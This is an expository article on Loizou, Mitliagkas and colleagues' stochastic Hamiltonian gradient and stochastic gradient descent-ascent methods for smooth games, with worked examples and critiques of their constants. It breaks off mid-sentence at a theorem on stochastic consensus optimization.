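# Ioannis Mitliagkas and Nicolas Loizou on stochastic methods for smooth games

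## Smooth games and why gradient descent-ascent can fail

A smooth game is an optimisation problem with several players. Each player adjusts its own continuous parameters to lower a differentiable loss that also depends on the other players' parameters. Machine learning researchers began to study such games seriously after Ian Goodfellow and co-authors introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other, in 2014. Ordinary neural network training minimises a single function, and gradient descent on a single function settles at a local minimum under broad conditions. That guarantee no longer holds when the losses are coupled, and the same gradient steps can circle the solution forever or drift away from it, even in games simple enough to solve by hand.

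Two papers from Mila, the machine learning institute in Montreal, prove that simple algorithms converge in such games under certain conditions, even though each step uses only a random sample of the data. Nicolas Loizou, Hugo Berard, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, Pascal Vincent, Simon Lacoste-Julien and Ioannis Mitliagkas presented *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* (2020) at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A year later, Loizou, Berard, Gauthier Gidel, Mitliagkas and Lacoste-Julien presented *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Ascent and Consensus Optimization for Smooth Games* (2021) at NeurIPS. Loizou, then at Mila and the Université de Montréal, was the corresponding author of both papers.

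### Players, costs and the game gradient

In the simplest case there are two players and one function g. Player 1 chooses x1 to make g small, and player 2 chooses x2 to make it large:

min over x1, max over x2, of g(x1, x2)

Player 2's loss is then −g, so the two losses add up to zero and the game is zero-sum. In the general version, there are k players. Player j controls x_j and minimises a loss f_j(x_j, x_−j), where x_−j denotes the other players' parameters, and the losses need not add up to zero.

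A GAN has two players. The generator network G turns random noise z into artificial data, such as an image. The discriminator network D receives either a real item or a generated one and outputs the probability that the item is real. In the original formulation the shared function is

g = E[log D(real item)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E denotes an average. It is high when the discriminator classifies well, so x2 holds the discriminator's weights and x1 the generator's. As Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out, Goodfellow and co-authors recommended a different cost for the generator in practice, one that gives stronger gradients early in training. That version is no longer zero-sum, which is one reason to want the k-cost definition.

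The usual notion of a solution is a Nash equilibrium: a point x* at which no player can lower its own cost by changing its own parameters alone. For a zero-sum game this means

g(x1*, x2) ≤ g(x1*, x2*) ≤ g(x1, x2*) for all x1 and x2.

Neural network costs are not convex, and a game with such costs may have no Nash equilibrium at all.

Gradient methods work with local information, which the game gradient ξ collects. It stacks each player's gradient of its own cost into one long vector. For two zero-sum players,

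ξ(x) = (∇_x1 g(x), −∇_x2 g(x)).

Gradient descent-ascent moves all players at once against this vector, x ← x − η ξ(x), with step size η. It stops only at a stationary point, where ξ(x) = 0. Every Nash equilibrium of an unconstrained smooth game is stationary, but a stationary point need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the game g = −x1² + x2², the origin is stationary even though both players are at the worst value available to them. If g is convex in x1 and concave in x2, every stationary point is a solution. In their 2020 paper, Loizou and colleagues assume that all stationary points are solutions. This assumption holds for convex-concave games and some others, and it lets them count convergence to a stationary point as success.

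The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of ξ and describes how the game gradient changes as the players move. When there is only one function to minimise, ξ is that function's gradient and J is its matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric. In a game, J is generally not symmetric. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018), Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues split it into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the players are jointly descending a single hidden function and gradient descent behaves as usual. Where the antisymmetric part is nonzero, it produces rotation and ξ is not the gradient of any function, so no single quantity's steady fall would show that training is making progress.

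### The game x1·x2

Take g(x1, x2) = x1·x2, with one number for each player. This is the smallest bilinear game, meaning a zero-sum game whose objective is linear in each player's parameters when the other's stay fixed. The game gradient is ξ = (x2, −x1), and the only stationary point is the origin, which is also the Nash equilibrium. A step of gradient descent-ascent is

x1 ← x1 − η x2
x2 ← x2 + η x1.

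The squares of the two new values add up to (1 + η²)(x1² + x2²), because the cross terms cancel. So every step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by one per cent a step, and after 100 steps the distance is about 1.64 times what it was.

The distance from the solution grows because each step is perpendicular to the line joining the current point to the solution. The inner product of the game gradient with the position is x2·x1 − x1·x2 = 0, so the two are always at right angles. By Pythagoras, a perpendicular step of any length ends further from the solution. The path therefore spirals outward. At η = 0.1, it completes a turn in about 63 steps, and its radius grows by about 37 per cent in that turn.

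Smaller steps only slow the players' movement away from the origin. A thousand steps at η = 0.01 cover roughly the same angle as a hundred at η = 0.1 and still end 5 per cent further out than they began. Since 1 + η² exceeds 1 for every positive η, no schedule of shrinking steps brings the players to the origin. Updating the players in turn, so that player 2 reacts to player 1's new value, helps somewhat. Gidel and colleagues proved that this alternating version stays bounded but never converges.

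Very simple GANs reduce to this game. In *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017), Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues considered data from a normal distribution with unknown mean v. The generator adds a vector θ to its noise, and the discriminator is linear with weights w. In the Wasserstein variant of GANs, the objective is the inner product of w and v − θ. This is the sum of one x1·x2 game per coordinate, with the solution moved to θ = v and w = 0. They simulated training with v = (3, 4) and the discriminator's weights clipped at 10. Gradient descent-ascent ended in a cycle around the solution. Adding a gradient penalty, momentum or extra discriminator steps narrowed the cycle but did not remove it.

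### Monotone games

What x1·x2 lacks is any pull towards the solution, and two standard conditions measure that pull. The game gradient is monotone if, for all points x and y,

⟨ξ(x) − ξ(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. In words: if two copies of the game start at different points and both move a tiny distance against their game gradients, the copies do not separate. The game gradient is strongly monotone if there is a constant μ > 0 such that

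⟨ξ(x) − ξ(y), x − y⟩ ≥ μ‖x − y‖²,

in which case the copies approach each other at a rate of at least μ. For a single function to minimise, these conditions amount to convexity and strong convexity.

Bilinear games sit at the very edge of the monotone class. For x1·x2 the inner product is exactly zero for every pair of points, so the game is monotone, and there is no μ > 0 for which it is strongly monotone. Adding a little curvature changes the picture. Let

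g = x1·x2 + (μ/2)x1² − (μ/2)x2².

Now ⟨ξ(x), x⟩ = μ‖x‖², and a gradient descent-ascent step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ημ)² + η². This factor is below 1 when η < 2μ/(1 + μ²). With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a hundred steps shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value, whereas in the purely bilinear game they grew it to 1.64. The limit on η falls with μ, so a game with strong rotation and a weak pull requires very short steps.

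### Averages, look-ahead steps and the effect of sampling

An old remedy for cycling is to use the average of all the points visited instead of the last one. If g is convex in x1 and concave in x2, the parameters lie in a bounded convex set, and the step size suits the number of steps T, then the averaged parameters approximate an equilibrium with an error of order 1/√T. This is an average-iterate guarantee, whereas a last-iterate guarantee applies to the parameters at the end of training.

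The difference matters for neural networks because the case for averaging rests on convexity. The function (x² − 1)² has its minima at −1 and 1, and their average, 0, is a local maximum. Similarly, the average of two sets of network weights that both work well may work badly, and Daskalakis and colleagues rule out averaging for GANs because the game between two deep networks is not convex-concave. The bounded set matters too. Gidel and colleagues showed that on the unconstrained game x1·x2, the average of the simultaneous iterates diverges along with the iterates, whereas the average of the alternating iterates, which stay bounded, converges.

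The extragradient method attacks the rotation directly. It takes a trial step to a look-ahead point, computes the game gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position:

x' = x − η ξ(x), then x ← x − η ξ(x').

On x1·x2, each look-ahead update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. The update is the same as plain gradient descent-ascent on the game with added curvature μ = η, which provides the pull toward the equilibrium that the original game lacks. The last iterate therefore converges without averaging.

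All of this assumes exact gradients. In machine learning, g is an average over n data samples, g = (1/n) Σ g_i, so ξ = (1/n) Σ ξ_i, where ξ_i is the game gradient for sample i. Computing the full sum at each step takes too much computation when n is large, so practical methods draw one sample or a small batch. The resulting update is stochastic gradient descent-ascent (SGDA), x ← x − η ξ_i(x), with i chosen at random. The sampled gradient is unbiased, meaning that its average over the draw equals ξ(x), but individual draws vary around that average.

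The sampled gradients still vary at the solution. For example, the samples g_1 = x1·x2 + x1 and g_2 = x1·x2 − x1 average to x1·x2, whose solution is the origin. The sampled gradients there are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and either one moves player 1 away from the solution. With a constant step size, the players therefore generally settle only into a neighbourhood of x*, even in a game with a strong pull towards it.

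Noise can make a method diverge, as well as reduce the accuracy of its final point. Chavdarova, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, proved that stochastic extragradient can diverge geometrically on an unconstrained bilinear game where the full-batch method converges. In their example, this happens whenever the batch contains at most half the data.

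A game made of n separate copies of x1·x2, one per data sample, shows the mechanism. Suppose the method draws one sample for the look-ahead step and another, independently, for the actual step. With probability 1/n the two draws agree, and the chosen copy enjoys the extragradient factor 1 − η² + η⁴. Otherwise the look-ahead moved some other copy, and the chosen one undergoes a plain descent-ascent step with factor 1 + η². The expected factor is

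1 + η²(1 − 2/n) + η⁴/n,

which exceeds 1 for every step size once n is at least 2. The correction that stabilises extragradient depends on the trial step and the real step seeing the same game, and independent sampling breaks that link. Chavdarova and colleagues responded with a version of extragradient that reduces the noise, and their convergence rates for it assume strong monotonicity.

### Two gaps in the theory

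By 2020, extragradient was known to achieve last-iterate convergence on bilinear games with exact gradients, and Daskalakis and colleagues had proved the same for optimistic mirror descent, which corrects each step using the previous gradient. For stochastic games, last-iterate guarantees required strong monotonicity. Without it, the available results covered only averaged iterates on compact (closed and bounded) domains, which excludes even the unconstrained game x1·x2 with sampled gradients. Loizou and colleagues addressed this gap in their ICML paper using descent on the Hamiltonian, which is half the squared length of the game gradient. They obtained the first global last-iterate guarantees, with explicit rates, for stochastic unconstrained bilinear games and for a wider "sufficiently bilinear" class that includes some non-convex non-concave problems.

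Earlier convergence proofs for SGDA in games with enough pull towards the solution assumed bounded noise, meaning that E‖ξ_i(x) − ξ(x)‖² ≤ c for a single constant c at every point x. Unconstrained games usually violate this assumption. Many of the classical proofs also covered only the averaged iterate. In the NeurIPS paper, Loizou and colleagues replaced the noise bound with expected co-coercivity, a weaker condition that allows the noise to grow with distance from the solution. Their SGDA theorems still require a pull of positive strength towards x*, so they don't cover x1·x2, which the Hamiltonian methods handle.

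## Stochastic Hamiltonian gradient descent and its guarantees

A game has no single objective that falls as training succeeds, but the length of the game gradient can play that part. The Hamiltonian of a game is

H(x) = ½‖ξ(x)‖².

It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly at the stationary points. Its gradient is Jᵀξ, the transposed Jacobian times the game gradient. Hamiltonian gradient descent is therefore the update

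x ← x − η J(x)ᵀξ(x).

For the objective x1·x2, the Hamiltonian is ½(x1² + x2²) and its gradient is Jᵀξ = (x1, x2). Each step of Hamiltonian gradient descent multiplies both coordinates by 1 − η, so the iterates move straight toward the origin, whereas descent-ascent spirals outward.

Balduzzi and colleagues named H the Hamiltonian in 2018, borrowing the term from mechanics. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Last-iterate convergence rates for min-max optimization*, proved the first convergence rates for the method, with exact gradients. The update uses second derivatives, which J contains, but doesn't require computing the whole matrix. Automatic differentiation computes ξ and then differentiates ½‖ξ‖², which gives the product Jᵀξ directly. According to Abernethy and colleagues, computing this product takes as much computation as two gradient evaluations.

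Descent on H does not distinguish solutions of the game from other stationary points. On g = −x1² + x2², it leads both players to the origin, their worst point, so the guarantees assume that every stationary point is a solution. Descent can also stall where ξ is nonzero but Jᵀξ = 0. This happens only if J is singular, so the convergence proofs need conditions on J.

### Two samples for one gradient

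With sampled data, ∇H is a product of two averages, one over the Jacobians J_i and one over the game gradients ξ_i. A single sample used for both factors estimates the average of the products, which is a different quantity. *Stochastic Hamiltonian Gradient Methods for Smooth Games* avoids this by expanding the square:

H = ½⟨(1/n) Σ ξ_i, (1/n) Σ ξ_j⟩ = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ½⟨ξ_i, ξ_j⟩.

H is thus an average of n² terms H_ij = ½⟨ξ_i, ξ_j⟩. If the algorithm draws i and j independently, the gradient of one term,

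∇H_ij = ½(J_iᵀξ_j + J_jᵀξ_i),

equals ∇H on average. Stochastic Hamiltonian gradient descent (SHGD) steps against it. Abernethy and colleagues had already shown that any unbiased estimate of ∇H with bounded size would give a convergence rate, but they did not construct one. Practical code, following work by Lars Mescheder and co-authors in 2017, reused the same samples in both factors.

A game with two samples shows the damage that reuse can do. Let g_i = a_i·x1·x2 + b_i·x1 with a = (3, −1) and b = (0, 2). Both averages are 1, so the full game is x1·x2 + x1, and its solution is x1 = 0, x2 = −1. With one reused sample, the method descends on the average of ½‖ξ_i‖² instead of H. In x2, that average is smallest at

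x2 = −(Σ a_i b_i)/(Σ a_i²) = 2/10 = 0.2.

No step size corrects this, because the method is minimising the wrong function. Larger batches reduce the error, but slowly. For a reused batch of size B, drawn with replacement, the minimum is at x2 = (2 − B)/(4 + B), an error of 6/(B + 4). With a batch of 100, the method still ends near −0.94 instead of −1.

Reusing a sample does no such harm when every ξ_i is zero at the solution, because the average of ½‖ξ_i‖² is then zero there too. Loizou and colleagues tested this case and found the biased version much faster than SHGD. They explain that each sample in the test game involved only its own pair of coordinates, so ∇H_ij was zero whenever i and j differed. With 100 samples, SHGD did not move in 99 draws out of 100.

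### Guarantees for bilinear games

In a stochastic bilinear game each sample has the form g_i = x1ᵀA_i x2 + b_iᵀx1 + c_iᵀx2. Write A for the average of the matrices A_i. H is then quadratic, and it is quasi-strongly convex:

H(x*) ≥ H(x) + ⟨∇H(x), x* − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖x − x*‖²,

where x* is the solution nearest to x and μ is the square of A's smallest nonzero singular value. Ordinary strong convexity would demand this inequality between all pairs of points, and it fails when A is singular and the solutions form a line or a plane.

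Two constants describe the noise. One is σ², the average of ‖∇H_ij(x*)‖², which measures how far the sampled gradients disagree at the solution. The other is the expected smoothness constant ℒ, for which

E‖∇H_ij(x) − ∇H_ij(x*)‖² ≤ 2ℒ(H(x) − H(x*)).

This condition lets the noise grow as the players move away from the solution. Gower, Loizou and colleagues (2019), in *SGD*, used it to analyse stochastic gradient descent on a single function, and the SHGD theorems for bilinear games come from applying their results to H. With a constant step η ≤ 1/(2ℒ),

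E‖x_k − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^k ‖x_0 − x*‖² + 2ησ²/μ.

The proof expands the squared distance to x* after one step. Quasi-strong convexity gives a decrease of ημ‖x − x*‖² + 2ηH(x), and expected smoothness bounds the noise term by η²(4ℒH(x) + 2σ²). When η ≤ 1/(2ℒ), the 2ηH(x) decrease is at least as large as the 4η²ℒH(x) part of the noise bound, so only 2η²σ² remains at each step.

SHGD therefore converges linearly to a neighbourhood of the solution, and a smaller step size shrinks the neighbourhood but slows convergence. To reach the solution itself, Loizou and colleagues keep the step size at η = 1/(2ℒ) for about 4ℒ/μ iterations and then decrease it roughly as 2/(μk). The expected squared distance to the solution is then at most 8σ²/(μ²k) plus a term that decreases as 1/k².

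Their variance-reduced method, L-SVRHG, keeps the linear rate all the way to the solution. It stores a reference point w and the full gradient ∇H(w), and steps against

∇H_ij(x) − ∇H_ij(w) + ∇H(w).

This estimate is unbiased, and its noise disappears as x and w approach the solution. After each iteration, the algorithm sets w to the current point with probability p. With step size 1/(6ℒ), each iteration multiplies the expected value of an error measure that includes the squared distance to the solution by at most max{1 − μ/(6ℒ), 1 − p/2}.

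Loizou and colleagues give the step size as 1/(6L_H) in the main text, where L_H is the smoothness constant of H as a whole, but as 1/(6ℒ) in the appendix. In their bilinear test game, L_H is 1/10,000 and ℒ is 1, so the two formulas give steps of about 1,667 and 1/6. A direct calculation for that game shows that the expected squared error diverges with the longer step.

The formula for ℒ has a similar problem. For single draws, Loizou and colleagues set ℒ equal to the largest smoothness constant among the H_ij. Gower and colleagues derived this formula for convex components, though their convergence theorems do not require the components to be convex. The H_ij are often not convex. In the two-sample game above, H_12 has curvature 3 × (−1) = −3. The formula gives ℒ = 9 there, but the definition gives 25, the square of the average of a_i². The guaranteed step is therefore 1/50, not 1/18.

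When the coefficients vary more widely, the error in the formula can make the method diverge. With a = (5, −3) and b = 0, the formula gives 25 and permits a step size of 1/50, but the true constant is 289. At that step size, the expected squared distance grows by a factor of 1 − 2/50 + 289/2500, about 1.08, at each iteration. The theorems are consistent with this example if one computes ℒ from its definition.

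### Sufficiently bilinear games

Abernethy and colleagues extended Hamiltonian descent to games in which the coupling between the players outweighs each player's own curvature. Suppose that the matrix of mixed second derivatives of g is square, with all its singular values between δ > 0 and Δ, and that each player's own second derivatives are at most L in size. Let α² and β² be the smallest eigenvalues, over all points, of the squares of the two players' own second-derivative matrices. The game is sufficiently bilinear if

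(δ² + α²)(δ² + β²) > 4L²Δ².

The condition puts no restriction on the sign of the curvature, so some of these games are neither convex in x1 nor concave in x2. Loizou and colleagues used the test game

g = F(x1) + δ·x1ᵀx2 − F(x2) + linear terms,

with a non-convex F. All the mixed singular values equal δ, and α and β may be zero, so the condition reduces to δ⁴ > 4L²δ², or δ > 2L. They took δ = 7 and L = 3. (In the code both carry a common factor of 1/100, which leaves the comparison unchanged.)

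H need not be convex in such a game. It does satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which for H reads

½‖∇H(x)‖² ≥ μH(x) for some μ > 0.

The slope can vanish only where H is zero, so descent cannot stall elsewhere. The condition follows from a lower bound on the Jacobian. If every eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least μ, then ½‖Jᵀξ‖² = ½ξᵀJJᵀξ ≥ μ·½‖ξ‖². For sufficiently bilinear games, one can take

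μ = [(δ² + α²)(δ² + β²) − 4L²Δ²] / (2δ² + α² + β²).

An exact gradient step with η ≤ 1/L_H lowers H by at least (η/2)‖∇H‖², hence by at least ημH, and linear convergence follows.

For sampled gradients the theorems resemble those for bilinear games but bound H instead of the distance. They use the expected residual constant ρ, which limits the variance of ∇H_ij(x) − ∇H_ij(x*) by 2ρH(x). With a constant step η ≤ μ/(L_H(μ + 2ρ)), SHGD satisfies

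E[H(x_k)] ≤ (1 − ημ)^k H(x_0) + L_H ησ²/μ.

With decreasing step sizes, the bound falls as 1/k. L-SVRHG again converges linearly if it restarts. Each round runs for 4/(μη) iterations with a sufficiently small step size η, then picks one of the points visited in that round uniformly at random as the start of the next. Each round at least halves the expected value of H.

"Last-iterate convergence" has a looser meaning here, because the theorem covers the randomly chosen point, not the final point of a round. This guarantee still avoids the difficulty with averaging, since the algorithm visited the point it returns and the argument does not require convexity.

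A more serious difficulty is that no game on the whole parameter space, including the test game with δ = 7, can satisfy the definition of the class. Loizou and colleagues require a constant C with E‖ξ_i(x)‖ < C at every x, which they use to bound L_H. But the PL condition forces ‖ξ(x)‖ to be at least √μ times the distance from x to the nearest stationary point. The lower bound on the Jacobian allows only one such point, so ‖ξ(x)‖ must grow without limit as x moves away from it. Abernethy and colleagues impose a similar bound on ‖ξ‖.

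This problem is easy to fix when the gradients are exact. H falls at every step, so the players stay in the bounded region where H is no larger than at the start, and constants that hold in that region are enough. A noisy step can take the players out of the region, and Loizou and colleagues give no argument that they stay inside, so the theorems for this class are best read as assuming that they do. The bilinear theorems do not have this problem, because J is constant in bilinear games and the smoothness of H does not depend on C.

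### The experiments

Both main test games had 100 samples and 100 parameters per player, and each matrix A_i had a single nonzero entry. Loizou and colleagues ran every method with 10 random seeds. The methods included SHGD, its biased version, L-SVRHG, SGDA, consensus optimization and SVRE, the variance-reduced extragradient method of Chavdarova and colleagues.

In the bilinear game, SHGD with decreasing step sizes converged sublinearly and L-SVRHG converged linearly, as the theory predicts. L-SVRHG was the fastest method and worked best with p = 1/n. Its step size was 10, sixty times the 1/6 that the theorem covers, so its measured speed doesn't test the proven rate. SHGD converged faster when it switched to decreasing step sizes after 10,000 iterations instead of the 40,000 that the theory recommends.

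Results were much the same for the sufficiently bilinear game. L-SVRHG converged there even without restarts, a case the theory doesn't cover. SGDA also converged in a two-dimensional version, though along a rotating path. Replacing the sparse matrices with random symmetric positive definite ones produced similar results in both games.

The comparison measures work in sampled gradients. A step uses 1 for SGDA, 2 for SHGD and its biased version, 4 + 2pn for L-SVRHG and 4 + pn for SVRE. With p = 1/n, the last two come to 6 and 5. This count includes the second differentiation in L-SVRHG when it computes a full gradient, but not when it computes a sampled one. If the second differentiation were always included, a step of SHGD would count as about 4. That weakens claims about speed by a constant factor, but doesn't change which rates are linear and which are sublinear.

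### First-order alternatives

Extragradient needs only first derivatives, and it diverges on some bilinear games when its two halves use independent samples. Reusing the sample within each update cures the divergence. In a bilinear game J_iᵀ = −J_i, so the look-ahead gradient is

ξ_i(x − ηξ_i(x)) = ξ_i(x) + ηJ_iᵀξ_i(x).

Each update combines a descent-ascent step with a Hamiltonian step that reuses a sample. The pull from the Hamiltonian step and the error from the noise are both of order η², so smaller steps do not reduce the final error. In SHGD the pull is of order η, so decreasing step sizes work.

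Li, Ma, Loizou and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Extragradient for Bilinear Games* that the last iterate of same-sample extragradient does not converge in general, even when the step size shrinks to zero. The average of the iterates does converge, and its squared distance to the solution is of order 1/K after K samples. Restarting from the average makes the influence of the starting point decay exponentially. If the noise vanishes at the solution, the restarted method converges linearly. Setting the restart schedule requires knowing the smallest singular value of A.

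Li and colleagues also assume that the noise in the matrices A_i is independent of the noise in the vectors b_i and c_i. The two-sample game violates this assumption because a and b vary together, so reusing the sample again causes bias. With η = 0.1, the iterates of same-sample extragradient average to x1 = −0.48, x2 = −0.76 instead of 0 and −1. The bias shrinks as η does, but averaging at a fixed step size does not remove it.

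Newer work has focused on noise of bounded variance or on constrained games. *RAMPAGE* (2026) presents an extrapolation method for convex-concave games, with a stochastic guarantee for an average of intermediate points. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a last-iterate rate over convex sets when players see only the payoffs of the moves they make (bandit feedback). It adapts a 2025 framework by Cai and co-authors, in which players stay close to a running average so that their current strategies converge with it. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) adds perturbations to extragradient and optimistic methods to stabilise the last iterate, and leaves open whether simple methods of this kind can achieve faster rates.

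Bilinear games do not strictly require second derivatives at all. Because ξ_i is linear in x up to a constant,

J_iᵀξ_j(x) = ξ_i(x) − ξ_i(x + ξ_j(x)),

and SHGD can compute its update from first-order gradients alone. Its advantage over same-sample extragradient comes from drawing two independent samples and from taking the Hamiltonian step without the descent-ascent step. In sufficiently bilinear games J varies from point to point and the identity fails. SHGD and L-SVRHG still use second derivatives there, and none of these first-order results extends to the non-convex non-concave members of that class.

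## Expected co-coercivity and the convergence of SGDA and consensus optimization

Because SGDA spirals outward on x1·x2, any proof that it converges must assume some pull towards the solution. In their NeurIPS paper, Loizou and colleagues assume that the solution x* is unique and that the game gradient is quasi-strongly monotone, meaning that for some μ > 0

⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖² for all x.

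This condition requires the inequality only for pairs of points that include x*, while strong monotonicity requires such an inequality for every pair. A short enough step against ξ always ends closer to x*, but two runs that start from other points may move apart for a while. The condition also makes x* the only stationary point, since ξ(x) = 0 implies x = x*.

As an example, Loizou and colleagues take constants L > μ > 0 and define

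ξ(x) = x·[(L + μ)/2 + ((L − μ)/2)·cos‖x‖].

The bracket stays between μ and L, so ξ is quasi-strongly monotone around x* = 0. With μ = 1 and L = 3 in one dimension, ξ(x) = x(2 + cos x). This is about 18.8 at x = 2π but only about 15.7 at x = 5π/2, so ξ is not monotone. Its slope includes the term −x sin x and is unbounded, so ξ is not Lipschitz either.

This ξ is the gradient of a non-convex function, so the example contains no rotation. In two dimensions, adding the rotating field (c·x2, −c·x1) for any constant c leaves ⟨ξ(x), x⟩ unchanged, and the resulting game has rotation but is still quasi-strongly monotone and not monotone.

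### Noise that grows with distance

Many earlier proofs assumed that E‖ξ_i(x)‖² ≤ c for some constant c and every x. On an unbounded space, this contradicts quasi-strong monotonicity, which implies ‖ξ(x)‖ ≥ μ‖x − x*‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since E‖ξ_i(x)‖² is at least ‖ξ(x)‖², the assumption can hold only within distance √c/μ of the solution x*.

Assuming only that the variance is bounded avoids the contradiction but still excludes most quadratic games. In a quadratic game, ξ_i(x) = J_i x + b_i, which differs from the average by (J_i − J)x + (b_i − b). Unless all samples share the same Jacobian, the variance grows with ‖x‖² in some direction, so it is unbounded.

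Loizou and colleagues replace these bounds with a condition built on co-coercivity. A game gradient is co-coercive with constant ℓ if

‖ξ(x) − ξ(y)‖² ≤ ℓ⟨ξ(x) − ξ(y), x − y⟩ for all x and y.

Co-coercivity allows the game gradient to change quickly between two points only where gradient steps also move the points closer together. It implies monotonicity, and it follows from strong monotonicity with a Lipschitz bound. For the gradient of a single function, co-coercivity is the same as convexity plus smoothness.

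Expected co-coercivity (EC) fixes one of the points at x* and averages over the sampling:

E‖ξ_v(x) − ξ_v(x*)‖² ≤ ℓ⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩.

The random vector v records which samples a step uses and with what weights, so the definition covers single draws, minibatches and non-uniform sampling. Write σ² for E‖ξ_v(x*)‖², the noise at the solution. Since ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², EC gives

E‖ξ_v(x)‖² ≤ 2ℓ⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩ + 2σ².

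Expected co-coercivity allows the sampled gradients to grow as the players move away from x*, provided that the inner product measuring the pull back toward x* grows too. It is the counterpart of expected smoothness, which uses the gap between a function's value and its minimum instead of the inner product.

An intermediate assumption in the literature is the growth condition, E‖ξ_i(x)‖² ≤ c1‖ξ(x)‖² + c2. Bounded variance is the case c1 = 1. If ξ is co-coercive, the growth condition implies a noise bound of the same form as the one above, but its constants have no known formula. Both assumptions imply the noise bound that the convergence proof uses. Loizou and colleagues call EC strictly weaker than both, but neither implies EC itself, which also limits how fast the sampled gradients can change near x*.

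In the setting of the paper, EC usually comes for free. Suppose that each ξ_i is Lipschitz with constant L_i and that ξ is quasi-strongly monotone. Then for single draws

E‖ξ_i(x) − ξ_i(x*)‖² ≤ (average of L_i²)·‖x − x*‖² ≤ (average of L_i²/μ)·⟨ξ(x), x − x*⟩,

so EC holds with ℓ equal to the average of L_i²/μ. The individual samples need not be monotone. The restrictive assumption is therefore the pull towards a single x*, not the condition on the noise. But a constant of order L²/μ is large, and the number of steps SGDA needs is proportional to ℓ/μ, hence to (L/μ)². When every sample is co-coercive, ℓ is at most the largest of their constants, which may be as small as L.

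### Convergence of SGDA

With a constant step size η ≤ 1/(2ℓ), SGDA satisfies

E‖x_k − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)^k ‖x_0 − x*‖² + 2ησ²/μ.

As for SHGD, the proof expands the squared distance after one step and averages over the draw:

E‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² = ‖x_k − x*‖² − 2η⟨ξ(x_k), x_k − x*⟩ + η²E‖ξ_v(x_k)‖².

The noise bound from EC replaces the last term by 2η²ℓ⟨ξ(x_k), x_k − x*⟩ + 2η²σ². The inner product then has total coefficient −2η(1 − ηℓ), which is at most −η because ηℓ ≤ 1/2. Quasi-strong monotonicity turns this into

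E‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)‖x_k − x*‖² + 2η²σ².

Over many steps the noise terms form a geometric series whose sum is at most 2η²σ²/(ημ) = 2ησ²/μ. The argument never compares two arbitrary points, so it doesn't need monotonicity, and it bounds the last iterate directly.

To reach x* itself, the players follow the SHGD step-size schedule, with the constants of ξ in place of those of H. In the decreasing phase, the step size is η_k = (2k + 1)/((k + 1)²μ). Then 1 − η_kμ = k²/(k + 1)², so multiplying the one-step inequality by (k + 1)² makes successive terms cancel. The resulting bound has the same form as SHGD's and falls as 1/k.

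The theorem also indicates how large a minibatch should be. Suppose that every sample is co-coercive, that ℓ_max is the largest of the samples' constants, and that ℓ_full is the constant of the full game gradient. For a batch of b samples out of n, drawn without replacement,

ℓ = [n(b − 1)/(b(n − 1))]·ℓ_full + [(n − b)/(b(n − 1))]·ℓ_max,
σ² = [(n − b)/(b(n − 1))]·σ_1²,

where σ_1² is the noise for single draws. Up to a logarithm, reaching a squared error of ε takes (2/μ)·max{bℓ, 2bσ²/(εμ)} sampled gradients in total. The first quantity rises with b and the second falls, so the best batch size is where they cross.

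Take n = 100, ℓ_full = 50, ℓ_max = 100 and 2σ_1²/(εμ) = 1,000. The lines cross near b = 16. Compared with single draws, that batch size saves only about 15 per cent of the sampled gradients, but it cuts the number of successive steps by a factor of about 19. Single draws are best when 2σ_1²/(εμ) ≤ ℓ_max. (Loizou and colleagues state this condition as σ_1² ≤ ℓ_max, which omits a factor that their formula for the best batch size contains.)

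### Rotation, curvature and consensus optimization

The constant ℓ/μ is large in games with strong rotation. Let

g = ½x1² + 10·x1·x2 − ½x2².

Here ‖ξ(x)‖² = 101‖x‖² and ⟨ξ(x), x⟩ = ‖x‖², so μ = 1 and ℓ = 101. With exact gradients and η = 1/202, the SGDA bound implies that each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 1/202. Shrinking it 10,000-fold therefore takes at most about 1,860 steps.

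The Hamiltonian of this game is (101/2)‖x‖², which curves equally in every direction. For full-batch Hamiltonian descent, the bound on the squared distance halves at each step, so 14 steps are enough. Both bounds are a little loose, since at these step sizes the methods take about 1,240 and 7 steps.

Descent on H can be slower than SGDA. In the game g = ½x1² − 50x2², there is no rotation, and the players have separate problems with curvatures 1 and 100. SGDA has ℓ/μ = 100, but the curvatures of H are the squares, 1 and 10,000, so Hamiltonian descent needs about a hundred times as many steps.

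Consensus optimization, which Mescheder and co-authors introduced in 2017 for training GANs, adds the two updates together. Loizou and colleagues analyse a stochastic form, SCO:

x ← x − η ξ_v(x) − γ ∇H_{u,v}(x).

Stochastic consensus optimization draws u and v independently and uses the unbiased estimate of ∇H from SHGD. Setting γ = 0 gives SGDA, setting η = 0 gives SHGD, and using all the data at each step gives deterministic consensus optimization.

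Their theorem assumes EC and quasi-strong monotonicity for ξ. It also assumes that H is quasi-strongly convex with constant μ_H and satisfies expected smoothness with constant ℒ. With η ≤ 1/(4ℓ) and γ ≤ 1/(4ℒ),

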